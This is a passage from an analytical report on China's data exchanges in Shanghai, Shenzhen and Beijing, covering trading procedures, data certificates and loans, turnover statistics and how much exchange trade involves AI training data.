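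### What an exchange's certificate would add

The standards' rules on purchased data do not mention exchanges or their certificates. They call for a contract, the seller's commitments with supporting papers, and a record of the developer's own review. An exchange can help with the first two. Its standard contract would probably serve as the transaction contract, and a lawyer's compliance opinion or a listing certificate could count as supporting papers. A listing also gives a dataset a fixed name and a named supplier, which the developer needs for its labels.

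An exchange's certificate does not easily replace the developer's own review. GB/T 45652 requires the developer to review both the data and the seller's commitments and documents, and an assessor looks for a record of that review. The Shanghai exchange checks only the form of sellers' documents. A developer that filed only the exchange's certificate would have no record of its own review, and it would still have to run the 5 percent checks.

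This is in some tension with the NDA's registration scheme, whose certificates are meant to save later parties a repeat review. The two can coexist if the certificate settles who holds the rights and the developer checks only the content. But the standards also require the developer to review the seller's commitments about where the data came from, and no text specifies whether a registration certificate would satisfy that requirement.

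GB/T 45652 provides for outside certification only when a developer collects fine-tuning data for a specialised field, where it recommends data certified by the industry or by a recognised third-party authority. An exchange might hope to become such an authority, but the standard does not say who qualifies, and the item is optional in the assessment. The certification also concerns specialist knowledge, such as whether medical answers are correct, and checking that a sale is legal would not establish whether the data is correct.

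The standards are hard to apply to exchange products that leave the records with the seller, such as query interfaces. A developer that trained a model using such a product could not easily draw 4,000 items for people to read, or label each one. It would need the seller to run the tests and share the results, an arrangement the standards do not describe.

It is also unsettled who pays when a certificate is wrong. The government's January 2025 plan on security in data circulation aims to define the parties' responsibilities more clearly, as part of a system that is meant to be largely in place by the end of 2027. Until then, a developer's protection against a seller's false statements depends mostly on its contract.

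### New rules in 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that commits the state to supporting AI research, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. The article places no specific duty on developers. Its main effect on training data is to give agencies a legal basis for funding and supervising it.

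In its June 2026 plan for AI data, the NDA promised more detailed rules on using data in training, according to MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026). On 26 November it released draft opinions with twelve measures for public comment. Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026) lists among the draft's aims the use of the three data rights in AI and clearer liability when data is transferred. The draft would support training on data that a firm has collected or generated, on data derived from other data, and on data obtained by agreement, as Yicai reported in *国家数据局征求意见 推动完善数据规则以赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). It also encourages firms to pay for data. If the final version keeps this wording, buying training data by contract will have clearer official backing, whether or not the sale goes through an exchange.

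Under the draft's section on outputs, AI firms must take reasonable and necessary measures against generating banned content or infringing others' privacy, trade secrets and copyright. A firm that has done so and followed the law can cite this as grounds for reduced liability or none, according to *国家数据局：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益* (2026), a report from the news outlet 财闻. This resembles the Supreme People's Court's approach. Buying data through an exchange might help a firm show that it took care, although the clause concerns model outputs and does not mention any particular way of buying data. The document is a draft of policy opinions, so even the final version will not change the copyright or personal-information laws.

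### How far the rules reach

The penalties that regulators have publicised in 2026 mostly concern duties unrelated to training data. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions on the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly. Mills writes for a small news site, but *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026), from a publication for foreign businesses, also attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling duties and new rules for particular sectors. Neither describes a penalty for breaking the training-data rules. Regulators may have imposed such penalties without publicising them, and the CAC can send a filing back for correction without announcing it.

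Officials can test outputs far more easily than training data. They can put questions to a chatbot and count the bad answers, but the data tests rely on samples that the developer or its contractor draws and reports. Inspectors can demand explanations under Article 19, but few outsiders could check a corpus of billions of documents. CSET's translators doubt that the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 are enforceable, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release models. Developers have some reason to report accurately, since a named executive signs the assessment report and is responsible if it is false.

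Article 2 of the final Interim Measures also excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures*, a law firm's commentary, lists the treatment of services to the public among the notable changes from the April 2023 draft. A carmaker's model for finding faults on its own production line needs no filing, and neither does a laboratory's experimental model. The Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and copyright law still apply to these organisations' data.

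If a laboratory opens its experimental model to the public, the assessment covers data the laboratory may have gathered years earlier, and it will need contracts, licences and source records from that time. Developers that might release a model therefore have a reason to keep these documents from the start, even before anyone can demand them.

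## How a trade works in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing

Under the training-data standards, an exchange can supply a developer with a contract, the seller's commitments and a named source. Whether it can also supply useful data depends on what sellers list and how they deliver it. The Shanghai exchange has published a good deal about its procedure, and one of its smaller shipping-data products is a convenient example.

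### One listing in Shanghai

COSCO Shipping Technology, part of the state-owned shipping group COSCO, runs a platform that tracks about 260,000 merchant ships. For the exchange, it made a narrower product, a record of the ports each ship has visited in the past six months. A buyer such as a marine insurer enters a ship's name and gets the departure port, arrival port, distance and duration of each voyage. The listing covers more than 70,000 ships. *企业数据资产化调研报告* (季, 单, 李 and colleagues, 2023), a study of the exchange's sellers that the exchange helped to commission, reproduces this listing and seven others.

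The seller must first register the data product. To do so, it has to show that the content is lawful, accurate and usable, and that it can prove where the data came from. It also needs a definite use for the product, with an example and test data, and the technical means to keep supplying and updating it. The parties must be able to put a price on the product. An assessor approved by the exchange checks the content and its origin.

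Law firms do much of the vetting. In Law.asia's *Data trading powers up with Shanghai debut*, the Shanghai lawyer Jiang Xiangyu says reviewers of the first products checked whether the parties had faced penalties or lawsuits over data in the previous three years, whether the sources were legal, whether the product contained anything banned from trade, and what security measures the seller had. Jiang called the process a double vetting because the exchange also reviews each product. But the exchange checks only the form of the documents, so its review adds little.

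Sellers also choose their reviewers. The Shanghai Municipal Economy and Information Technology Commission's *Interim Procedures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Data Trading Venues* (2023), in force until April 2025, let traders pick their own service firms and agree on the fee. The reviewing law firm therefore works for the seller, much as a credit-rating agency works for the issuer of a bond.

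A product that passes receives a numbered registration certificate, and the exchange lists it. All eight listings that 季 and colleagues reproduce had a compliance report and a quality report, but none had a valuation. The port-call record cost 20,000 yuan a year, and a dashboard of farm data for local officials cost 3 million. The other six prices were "negotiable", so a newcomer could learn almost nothing from the list about what similar data costs.

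The buyer can try the product on test data and must explain what it wants the data for. When the exchange opened, it allowed a deal only if the buyer described the exact situation in which it would use the data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *Shanghai launches data exchange* (2021). An insurer checking a ship's history can do that easily. A developer looking for text to pretrain a general model would find it harder, because pretraining prepares a model for uses that nobody has chosen yet. Fine-tuning data, such as questions and answers for a legal chatbot, fits the rule better.

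The two sides then agree on a price and sign a contract, the seller delivers, the buyer pays, and the exchange issues a trading certificate. Under the 2023 rules, a bank or payment company handled the money and kept each customer's funds in a separate account. The rules also barred the exchange from trading on its own platform, which national law still does not do, and required it to keep its records for at least 20 years. If there is a dispute, the parties can ask the exchange to mediate, or go to arbitration or court.

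### How the data reaches the buyer

The seller delivers the data directly to the buyer, without passing it through the exchange. "We didn't put the data onto this data exchange platform," the exchange's vice president, Yong Lu, said in GovInsider's *How China's open data trading could power growth*. If the data is sensitive, the seller delivers it in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the buyer can work with the records but not take them away.

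The simplest direct delivery is a file, which gives the buyer its own copy. With a query service like the port-call record, the buyer gets answers one at a time and the seller keeps the database. The exchange's first deal gave the buyer even less access to the data. The Shanghai branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) obtained a company's authorisation, and the local power utility, State Grid Shanghai, analysed that company's electricity use and payments. The bank received the analysis to help it detect fraud and decide on loans.

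Sellers can also restrict how customers use their data. City News Service describes a data space in Shanghai, a shared system for controlled exchange, where a provider can limit how often, for how long and for what purpose a customer uses its data. The system records compliance, security and quality checks on a blockchain, a ledger that is hard to alter. The limits on use work well for a query service, which the seller can switch off. They are harder to enforce on a file that has left the seller's computers, and harder still on a model trained on that file.

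For training, the delivery method matters as much as the contents. A developer that receives a file can sample it, filter it and label each item, as the standards require. In a sandbox, the developer would have to bring its model to the data and find enough computing power there. That might be practical for fine-tuning a small diagnostic model on one hospital's scans, but not for pretraining a large language model on text from thousands of sources.

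### Shenzhen

The Shenzhen city government set up the city's data exchange, which opened officially on 15 November 2022 after a one-year trial. The South China Morning Post's *State-run Shenzhen Data Exchange starts official trading after 1-year trial* reported 484 registered companies, made up of 98 data providers, 91 brokers and 295 current or prospective buyers. Shenzhen Daily's *Data exchange inaugurated at hi-tech fair* (2022) reported that deals in the trial year served 53 kinds of use, including financial technology, digital marketing and public services.

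Shenzhen set out its trading procedure in a city regulation, *深圳市数据交易管理暂行办法* (2023), which the city's Development and Reform Commission issued with effect for three years from March 2023. A seller that was not a data merchant had to find one to sponsor it. The sponsor's role comes from the stock market, where a sponsor prepares a company's listing and vouches for it. The merchant explained the data's source, its authorised uses and how the seller had processed it, and supplied a compliance report from an outside firm. A quality assessment was optional. The seller could offer raw data as well as processed products, but not data that identified a particular person on its own.

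The exchange reviewed the seller's description and sample and the buyer's stated purpose, and it provided an environment for testing sample data. A speech-recognition company could test some recordings there before paying for the rest, though it would depend on the seller to choose a representative sample. The exchange then reviewed the contract and filed a copy, and it was to keep a log of the trade for at least 30 years.

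The regulation banned centralised bidding and market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell at prices they quote), so each buyer and seller had to agree on a price between themselves. This left the exchange poorly placed for the price discovery that the four agencies now expect of exchanges. Instead, it was to develop measures of a dataset's value based on its quality, the consistency of its samples, its contribution to a computation and its business use. The contribution measure could be the most useful for AI if it came to mean how much a model improves after training on the data.

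Shenzhen has since concentrated on standards for the review itself. The city government (深圳市政府), explaining its standard for compliance assessment, said that without agreed criteria firms struggled to both protect rights and put data to use. It hoped clear criteria would give companies the confidence to trade on the exchange. The standard, *数据交易合规评估规范* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2025, a month after a companion standard on trading services, *数据交易服务规范* (2024).

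Tongguan Technology wanted to list an index on the Shenzhen Data Exchange showing how much shops in a given area take in card and phone payments, and at what times. *"区块商户支付指数"数据产品在深圳数据交易所上市合规评估*, by the lawyers 吴 and 常, reports that the exchange looked closely at personal and banking information, including whether shoppers had authorised this use of their payment data and whether anyone could reverse the processing to identify them. The lawyers also recommended changes to how the company managed its data. A review like this improves the seller's practices as well as its paperwork, although the account comes from the law firm that did the work. Reviewing two million web documents would be a much bigger job than reviewing this index.

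The exchange also specialises in public bodies. The 2023 regulation encouraged city-funded institutions and municipal state firms to trade there, which gave the exchange customers that the government could influence. In May 2024 a technology company combined high-resolution data from the national weather service with data on urban industries and sold the result through the exchange, according to CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* (2025). Shenzhen has also promoted cross-border sales.

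### Beijing

The Beijing International Big Data Exchange is wholly state-owned and publishes its charges. 侯 and 施 describe four kinds of service: admission to the exchange, support during a trade, advice on matching buyers with sellers, and delivery. The exchange charges for the last three and has waived the admission fee to attract companies. It earns more when it does more in each deal, so it has a commercial reason to take on the work of data merchants. 侯 and 施 observe a drift towards this role across the exchanges.

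At the end of 2024 the exchange had more than 3,000 registered products and had leased around 300 high-quality datasets, according to Beijing Daily's *Beijing International Data Exchange Records Nearly CNY 10 Billion in Registered Transactions* (2025). It had also mapped the available data in more than ten fields. It planned to expand in healthcare, transport and public services, and to encourage large state firms and internet companies to join, which suggests that it still had too few of them.

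Leasing suits data because the owner can lease the same dataset to several customers. It suits model training less well, because a developer that deletes the dataset when the lease ends still has the model trained on it. Unless the contract covers use of the model after the lease, a one-year lease may be worth as much as an outright purchase to a developer that does not need the data for its next model.

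Beijing's 3,000 products do not show that its marketplace is larger than Shanghai's, because Beijing counts registered products, which may not all be on sale, while Shanghai counts listed ones. Shanghai started with 20 products in November 2021, had more than 1,600 from nearly 200 companies two years later, and passed 2,700 by mid-2024. Subsidies also affect the counts. In 2023 Pudong, the district where the Shanghai exchange is based, offered the exchange up to 100,000 yuan for each local company that listed a product for the first time, whether or not the product sold, under *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区专项发展资金支持数据要素市场发展实施细则* (2023).

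### Data for AI

Sellers have offered training data on the exchanges since at least 2021, when TechNode found annotated speech and images on Beijing's site. In 2023, He and Arcesati noted experiments with trading AI training data. "High-quality dataset" is now the state's term for data that is ready to train a model, so Beijing's 300 leased datasets probably include a good deal of AI data. Beijing Daily does not report their contents, lessees or prices.

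Driving and robot data have attracted the most recent attention. In April 2026 the Shenzhen exchange formed a partnership with Xunce, a Hong Kong-listed company that sells data systems to businesses. They plan to develop standards for data used in robots, self-driving vehicles and smart devices, and to expand a system for trading data by the token, the small unit of content that a model processes. Xunce is moving from subscriptions to charges that rise with use (Lee, *Xunce linked up with a state-run exchange*). Usage charges suit data that a model retrieves each time it answers a question, but it is less obvious how to apply them to training, where a developer may process a dataset a few times and never open it again. Xunce's shares rose 15.6 percent on the first trading day after the announcement, although the agreement was to develop a market and involved no sale of data.

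The online retailer JD.com has registered its rights in a dataset for embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls robots and other physical machines. Wang Xiaotian, who manages JD's products in this field, said JD would first use the data to train its own models and later open it to robotics companies and research institutes, if it could do so safely and lawfully (吴 and 刘, 2026, *56家企业和机构获得我国首批数据产权"身份证"*). So far, registration has confirmed JD's rights in data it already had.

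Another registered product, in Shanghai's Lin-gang free-trade area, contains chain-of-thought reasoning, the written-out steps that developers use to teach models to solve problems. Its owner registered it as intellectual property in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Lin-gang registers China's first cross-border data IP* (2025), but this registration was not a sale either.

An announcement would need to name the buyer and the data, and preferably the price, to show that an exchange supplied a model developer. The best-documented deals involve banks. One possible exception is BaseBit.ai, a private data-analysis company that bought data on the Shanghai exchange in the exchange's first days, according to Sixth Tone's *Companies in Shanghai Take First Steps to Trade Data Like Stocks* (2021). The article does not specify what the company bought or for how much. BaseBit.ai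 also supplied the exchange with technology, so it had a reason to be an early customer whether or not it needed the data.

China's 39 working exchanges listed 38,925 products in January 2025, according to CTILS, mainly for finance and tax, marketing, shipping, smart cities and credit services. Model training was not among the main uses, but that may have changed, since the central government's strongest push for AI data came later.

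The lack of well-publicised purchases by large AI developers is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that they buy little on the exchanges. Exchanges choose which deals to announce and have a strong incentive to announce a sale to a famous AI company. But the buyer may insist on secrecy, since competitors would learn how it trains its models from a list of the datasets it bought. Some exchange websites also do not open from abroad, so foreign researchers struggle to check what is on sale.

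### Certificates and loans

All three exchanges now also register data property rights, a service that does not need a buyer. *一张数据凭证，背后有何资产红利？* (高, 2026) reports that they are on the NDA's first list of bodies allowed to do this. The national registration system began trial operation in September 2026, and the first 56 certificates went to state firms, public institutions and private companies in more than ten industries. More than 15 of the certificates concerned AI applications.

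By 31 October the Shanghai exchange had issued its first 15 certificates. They covered shipping and aviation, finance, commodities, AI and smart agriculture, and included both established products and datasets for new technologies, according to 每日经济新闻's *上海数据交易所已核发首批15份数据产权登记凭证* (2026). Under the rules, exchanges and other data service institutions must accept the certificates and may not repeat the review, or charge for repeating it, without good reason.

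A seller in Shanghai can now collect four different certificates for one product:

| Certificate | Issued by | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Product registration | Shanghai Data Exchange | The product met the conditions for listing |
| Trading certificate | Shanghai Data Exchange | A particular sale took place |
| Data property rights | Any registration body on the NDA's list | Who may hold, use or operate the data |
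| Data product IP | Shanghai Intellectual Property Administration | The registrant's claim to a processed data product |

Of these, IP registration has grown fastest. Shanghai began issuing IP certificates in December 2024 and had issued 1,097 by the end of February 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's data product IP registrations surpass 1,000* (2026). The government's *IP registration of data products shows positive outcomes in Shanghai* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the applications up to early January came from the AI sector. AI companies evidently find the certificates useful, though not necessarily for selling data, because a certificate can also help a company borrow, defend itself in court or impress investors.

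Early on, companies used their data to borrow money. China Daily's *Shanghai enhances data IP protection with new system* (2025) reported that 74 of the first 158 products to pass the city's IP review were later listed on the exchange. The first transaction involving them, according to the article, was a pledge of data for 100 million yuan in financing, rather than a sale. Tongguan Technology used the payments index it had listed in Shenzhen and the data on its balance sheet to get a 6 million yuan loan from Minsheng Bank's branch in nearby Dongguan. The bank took no collateral and treated the data as evidence of the company's creditworthiness.

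The Shanghai exchange has gone furthest into finance. In June 2024 it opened a separate market for data assets. The first city-level assets there were a collection of data from Deqing, a county in neighbouring Zhejiang province, valued at about 192 million yuan, which the county's data company wanted to borrow against. By then the exchange had worked with more than 20 financial institutions and arranged over 100 million yuan of credit for ten companies, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SDE officially launches data asset trading market* (2024). Shenzhen has mainly added compliance standards and the new token project. Beijing still charges mainly for individual trades, although 侯 and 施 cite an April 2025 city plan to link its data exchange with the Beijing Stock Exchange.

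Accounting rules encourage this shift. Since the Finance Ministry's provisional rules of August 2023, companies have been able to record qualifying data on their balance sheets at cost. Data that a company makes for one customer and sells outright generally counts as inventory, and data it licenses to several customers generally counts as an intangible asset. Most of the companies that 季 and colleagues interviewed that year had not started, because the rules apply only to future accounts. The companies also expected difficulty allocating costs to data.

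A lender cannot work out from the recorded cost what the data would sell for. A bank that accepts a lorry as collateral can check the price of used lorries and sell it if the borrower defaults, but with a dataset it has to find a buyer for something with few comparable sales and, very often, a price marked "negotiable". Tang Qifeng, the Shanghai exchange's general manager, made accurate valuation and a plan for disposing of failed assets conditions for entering the new market. Both depend on other companies being willing to buy the data.

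## How much data is traded on the exchanges

The exchanges' turnover is the most obvious evidence that companies are willing to buy data, and each of the largest exchanges has reported more than a billion yuan of trade in a year. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which compiled the longest list of trading volumes, found that the exchanges publish no detailed figures. Instead, research institutes, trade publications and news media occasionally release totals. Some of these conflict, and it is often unclear whether a total covers one year or the exchange's whole life, and whether it includes deals that companies agreed privately and only registered with the exchange. The USCC treated a figure as cumulative unless its source specified otherwise.

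In *中国のビッグデータ利活用に関する動向*, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2026), took dated totals for five exchanges from an index by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The table combines these with the USCC's list and a few other reports.

| Exchange | Trade (yuan) | Period | Annual or cumulative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 1.1 billion | Trial period to November 2022 | About one year | South China Morning Post |
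| Shenzhen | 5 billion | 2023 | Annual | USCC |
| Shenzhen | 8.39 billion | To March 2024 | Cumulative | JETRO |
| Shenzhen, cross-border only | 312 million | To March 2025 | Cumulative | CTILS |
| Beijing | 2 billion | 2023 | Annual | USCC |
| Beijing | 4.5 billion | To June 2024 | Cumulative | JETRO |
| Beijing | Nearly 10 billion | To December 2024 | Cumulative | Beijing Daily |
| Guiyang | 2 billion | 2023 | Annual | USCC |
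| Guiyang | 4.95 billion | To August 2024 | Cumulative | JETRO |
| Shanghai | 1.1 billion | 2023 | Annual | USCC |
| Shanghai | 2.46 billion | To June 2024 | Cumulative | JETRO |
| Guangzhou | 2.5 billion | To December 2023 | Cumulative | JETRO |
| Fujian | 3 billion | To December 2024 | Cumulative | USCC |
| Zhejiang and Hangzhou together | 6 billion | To December 2024 | Cumulative | USCC |
| Zhengzhou | 4.2 billion | To December 2025 | Cumulative | USCC |

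The other seven exchanges on the USCC's list are much smaller. Their cumulative totals run from 106 million yuan in Deyang, a city in Sichuan province, to 1.5 billion yuan in Hunan.

Figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Zhengzhou's total is the only one here that runs to the end of 2025. When the Shenzhen exchange opened in 2022, its chairman, Li Hongguang, told a local media outlet that it aimed to trade 10 billion yuan of data in 2025, but there seems to be no public figure showing whether it did.

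### Checking the totals against each other

The Shenzhen exchange's figures are fairly consistent. It had traded 8.39 billion yuan by March 2024, including 6.1 billion during the trial period and 2023. That leaves about 2.3 billion for the last weeks of 2022 and the first quarter of 2024, a slightly faster pace than in 2023. The Shanghai exchange's figures are also consistent. Its deputy general manager put monthly turnover above 100 million yuan in 2023 (Jin, 2023, *China's Data Trading Market Size Reached USD12.3 Billion Last Year, Report Shows*), which matches a total of 1.1 billion for the year.

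Beijing's totals are harder to reconcile. The exchange reached 4.5 billion yuan in a little over three years and nearly 10 billion six months later. That implies about 5.5 billion in half a year, compared with 2 billion in the whole of 2023. A few very large deals could explain the jump, but a change in what the exchange counts seems more likely. Beijing Daily's headline calls the later total "registered transactions", whereas JETRO describes the earlier total, from June, as cumulative trade. If the exchange added deals that companies had made privately and then filed, its total could double without any increase in the trade it arranged.

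Guiyang's turnover changed even more abruptly. By late 2022, the exchange had completed deals worth about 201 million yuan in more than seven years. It reported ten times as much for 2023 alone. Its total by August 2024 is somewhat uncertain. JETRO puts it at 4.95 billion yuan, but a Xinhua headline from that month, cited by the USCC, gives 5.4 billion.

Some of this turnover may come from products other than data. JETRO describes Guiyang as specialising in computing resources, and the USCC lists algorithmic tools among the exchange's main products. Shenzhen's regulation allows trade in "data tools", which CTILS explains as the software and hardware that data services need. A company that rents servers or buys data-cleaning software through an exchange adds to the exchange's turnover, although no dataset is sold.

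During its trial period, the Shenzhen exchange reported 415 deals worth 1.1 billion yuan, an average of about 2.7 million. A year's subscription to COSCO's record of ships' port calls, listed in Shanghai, cost 20,000 yuan, less than 1% of that average. A few big contracts may have raised the average, and most of the money probably came from large institutions. Li said at the time that most companies were still waiting to see how data trading developed.

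### The exchanges' share of the market

Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, gave national estimates for 2024 at a conference on 10 January 2025. According to CTILS, he said the whole data market was expected to exceed 160 billion yuan, up more than 30 percent on the year before. Trade on the exchanges, including registered transactions, was expected to exceed 30 billion yuan, about double the 2023 figure. CAICT was still describing these as expected figures in October 2025.

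The exchanges handled 30 billion of the 160 billion yuan in data traded in 2024, or about 19 percent, which the USCC rounds to 20. If exchange trade doubled that year and the market grew by 30 percent, the exchanges had about 15 billion of some 123 billion yuan in 2023, or roughly 12 percent. The USCC reports a share below 5 percent for 2021.

Estimates of the market's size in 2021 differ. The Shanghai Data Exchange's 2023 market report put the market at 87.7 billion yuan in 2022. Its next report forecast 715.9 billion for 2030, with growth of 46.5 percent a year from 2021 to 2025 and 20.3 percent a year after that. These figures imply a market of about 62 billion yuan in 2021 and 284 billion in 2025. Five percent of 62 billion is about 3 billion, so exchange trade rose at least tenfold by 2024, while the market grew to roughly two and a half times its earlier size.

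This comparison mixes estimates that disagree. The NDA's market would have had to grow by almost 80 percent in a year to reach 284 billion yuan in 2025, so the Shanghai exchange's researchers either expected exceptionally fast growth or count more things as data trade than the NDA does. The USCC mentions estimates of more than 200 billion yuan for the annual market, which would make 30 billion yuan at most 15 percent of the total.

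Much of the market also has little to do with AI. Companies were buying credit reports, business information and database subscriptions long before data exchanges existed. CAICT gives the example of CNKI, which sells universities and other customers access to academic literature. In 2022 China's market regulator found that CNKI had abused its dominant position. Established suppliers like CNKI account for part of the off-exchange trade, so the exchanges could gain or lose market share without any change in how AI developers get their data.

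The NDA's figure for the exchanges, which implies about 45 billion yuan of trade in 2023 and 2024 together, can be checked only loosely. The latest totals for the 16 exchanges on the USCC's list, with JETRO's and Beijing Daily's figures used where they are more precise or more recent, also add up to about 45 billion yuan, but over the exchanges' whole lives. The two sums are compatible because several of the totals stop in early or mid-2024 and the list omits more than 20 smaller exchanges. The match is weak confirmation, however, because the exchanges report their own trade under the NDA's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for its yearly survey of data resources. Local data offices review these reports, but their officials often want their exchange to succeed.

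News reports on exchange trade sometimes also give a much larger figure for China's whole "data industry", which was worth an estimated 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, up 15.7 percent (Yin and Liu, 2026). Nearly three-quarters of that came from software, including AI applications, and from data resource products such as token services (GDN Online, 2026). The 30 billion yuan traded on the exchanges in 2024 is less than half a percent of the industry's 2025 total. Data-backed securities, of which companies had issued about 20 billion yuan by May 2026, are a form of borrowing and do not belong in the trade figures either.

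### What registered transactions add

The NDA's figure of 30 billion yuan does not separate deals that the exchanges arranged from deals they only registered afterwards. A sale adds the same amount to turnover whether an exchange introduced a carmaker to a weather service and handled the contract, or the two signed a contract themselves and then filed it with the exchange to get a certificate.

Existing data sales can also move onto an exchange without any new data reaching anyone. When the Shenzhen exchange opened, the state-owned electricity company China Southern Power Grid was already selling banks credit information based on companies' electricity use. It then planned to list the same data on the exchange, according to the South China Morning Post. If the banks renewed their purchases there, the exchange's turnover would have risen and off-exchange trade would have fallen.

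Nobody outside the exchanges can calculate how much counting registrations inflates their share of the national market. If registrations made up half of the 30 billion yuan, the exchanges would have arranged about 9 percent of the market, and if they made up four-fifths, the share would be less than 4 percent. Beijing's jump in late 2024 suggests the effect could be large. Its 5.5 billion yuan equals nearly a fifth of all exchange trade that year, so a change in how one exchange counts could noticeably alter the national figure.

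Companies may register a private sale only to get a certificate for their accountants or bank, and state-owned companies may do so to show that they have followed government policy. This matters in Guiyang, where government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold as of 2023, according to the USCC. The exchanges also like to report growth, particularly when they have announced a target, as Shenzhen's has.

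Turnover can also count the same data more than once. If a logistics firm sells its lorry records to a processor for 1 million yuan, and the processor sells the cleaned dataset to a developer for 3 million, an exchange that handles both deals records 4 million yuan in turnover. Economists who measure national output avoid this by counting only the value each firm adds, but the exchanges report total sales.

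### The 39.8 percent growth of 2025

The NDA's yearly survey found that the value of enterprise data products and services sold rose by 39.8 percent in 2025, and the number of such products by 29.29 percent (邱, 2026, *我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*). The NDA repeated both figures at a press conference in June (第一财经, 2026, *2025年我国企业数据产品和服务交易额同比增长39.8%*). Neither report gives an amount in yuan. Applying the 39.8 percent rate to the NDA's market estimate for 2024 gives about 224 billion yuan, but that is right only if both figures cover the same sales.

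The survey covers centrally owned state companies, some banks, the exchanges, and two other kinds of company. Data service firms are included if they have at least 20 million yuan of main-business revenue and spend at least a tenth of it on developing data technology and products. Companies that use data are included if they have at least 100 million yuan of main-business revenue and run their own data centre, computing centre or private cloud. A data merchant with sales of 5 million yuan is outside the survey, and many sellers on the exchanges may be that small.

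The rules define income from data products and services as what a company earns from products it has developed, such as paid datasets and information verification. Income from checking customers' identities for banks therefore counts, whether the company sells the service through an exchange or by direct contract. On this reading, the 39.8 percent figure covers sales both on and off the exchanges, so it does not show which grew faster.

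The figure may instead come from a separate form that exchanges fill in, which has one line for sales of datasets and another for sales of "data products and services". The announcement's wording resembles the second line, although the word "enterprise" suggests that the NDA used companies' income. If the figure came from that line, it would leave out datasets, the products a model developer is most likely to want.

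The survey's figures for buyers suggest slower growth than the 39.8 percent rise in sales. The companies in the sample spent 22.36 percent more on data in 2025 than in 2024. Every sale is also a purchase, so the two rates would be about equal if both covered the whole market. The gap could come from buyers outside the sample, or from companies that record a data service as another kind of expense. The lower rate is as good a guide to the growth of data trade as the higher one.

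Only 11.65 percent of the sampled companies had bought any data, though more than 30 percent had in finance and in software and IT services. Leading internet platforms and centrally owned state companies spent on average 60 times as much as the rest. JETRO reports that 66.1 percent of industry-leading companies bought data in 2024. The two percentages describe different groups, but together they suggest that a small number of large companies do most of the buying. Some of China's biggest platforms also train large models, but the survey results do not separate the data they bought for training from the data they bought for advertising or credit checks.

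### How much of the turnover is AI training data

No exchange or government agency appears to publish the share of exchange turnover that comes from data for training AI. The NDA's survey rules require each exchange to report how its total turnover divides between datasets and other data products and services, and to break both down into 20 industries. Dataset sales would be a rough upper limit on the training data that exchanges sell as files, since some buyers, such as insurers or market researchers, may use datasets for other purposes.

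Data service firms must report how much data they exchanged with data exchanges, how much they bought and what they paid, and how much they used to develop AI. The National Data Administration could use these figures to estimate what share of AI firms' data comes through the exchanges. The results it announced for 2025 include the total amount of data used for AI training and inference (running finished models), but not how much data AI firms bought or where they bought it.

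The published evidence is therefore indirect. Model training was not among the main uses of exchange products in January 2025. Beijing's rough count of datasets for AI is also uncertain. The English version of Beijing Daily's report says the exchange leased around 300 high-quality datasets, while CAICT, citing the Chinese article, says it released them. "Leased" is probably a mistranslation, in which case the 300 are datasets on offer and the count is not evidence that anyone paid for them.

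iFlytek, an AI company best known for speech recognition, added about 67 million yuan of purchased data to its balance sheet in 2024. CAICT notes that the company did not disclose its suppliers in detail. Even if it bought all of this data through exchanges, the purchases would make up about 0.2 percent of the exchanges' turnover of 30 billion yuan. iFlytek may also have bought data that it recorded as an ordinary expense, so its total spending could be higher.

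Some sellers' accounts do not show how much data they sell. Geovis, a Chinese satellite-imagery company, reported that it had developed 50 remote-sensing datasets and listed products on five exchanges. CAICT points out that Geovis's balance sheet includes no data resources, so readers cannot learn the prices of these products or the scale of the business from its annual report. Some of the datasets could suit developers of models that interpret satellite images, but the listings do not show that any were sold.

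JETRO's two examples of data trading fit this pattern. In the exchange deal, the Bank of Shanghai bought a product based on motorway toll records through the Shanghai exchange. The records show each lorry's type, route and load, and how often it travels, and the bank uses them to assess loans to drivers with little credit history. In the off-exchange deal, AgiBot, a maker of humanoid robots, bought several thousand hours of training data in 2026 from a robotics centre in Hubei province. The data recorded movements such as picking up a cup and folding clothes. JETRO calls this China's first data deal between companies for AI that controls physical machines. Unless the two sides later registered their contract, the deal added nothing to any exchange's turnover.

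### Turnover and influence on models

The turnover figures are good enough to show that the second wave of exchanges has done better than the first. Guiyang's annual turnover was less than 5 million yuan in 2020, while several exchanges reported billions in 2023. Registrations and sales of computing power might account for much of the 2023 turnover, but probably not all of it. The figures also show Shenzhen well ahead of Shanghai that year, but they are too imprecise for finer comparisons, such as whether Beijing has since overtaken Shenzhen.

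Turnover figures are poor evidence of how much the exchanges affect what models learn, because the price of data is only loosely related to its effect on a model. A bank that pays 3 million yuan for a year of credit queries adds 3 million yuan to turnover but has no effect on any language model. A developer that downloads a free dataset of mathematical solutions may make its model much better at mathematics without adding to turnover. The open-web text that makes up most of a pretraining set also adds nothing to turnover.

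Turnover also excludes barter unless the parties price the deal. If a hospital swaps scans for a diagnostic tool without pricing the deal, the scans add nothing to turnover, even if they are essential to a model.

Sales of training data therefore would not show how much influence the exchanges have. A set of a few thousand expert answers might cost less than an average Shenzhen deal and still change how a medical model behaves, and a corpus that a developer has bought may still fail the 5 percent check. Measuring the exchanges' influence would require knowing which developers bought which datasets and what they then trained on, information that the developers have.

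## What official counts of AI datasets show

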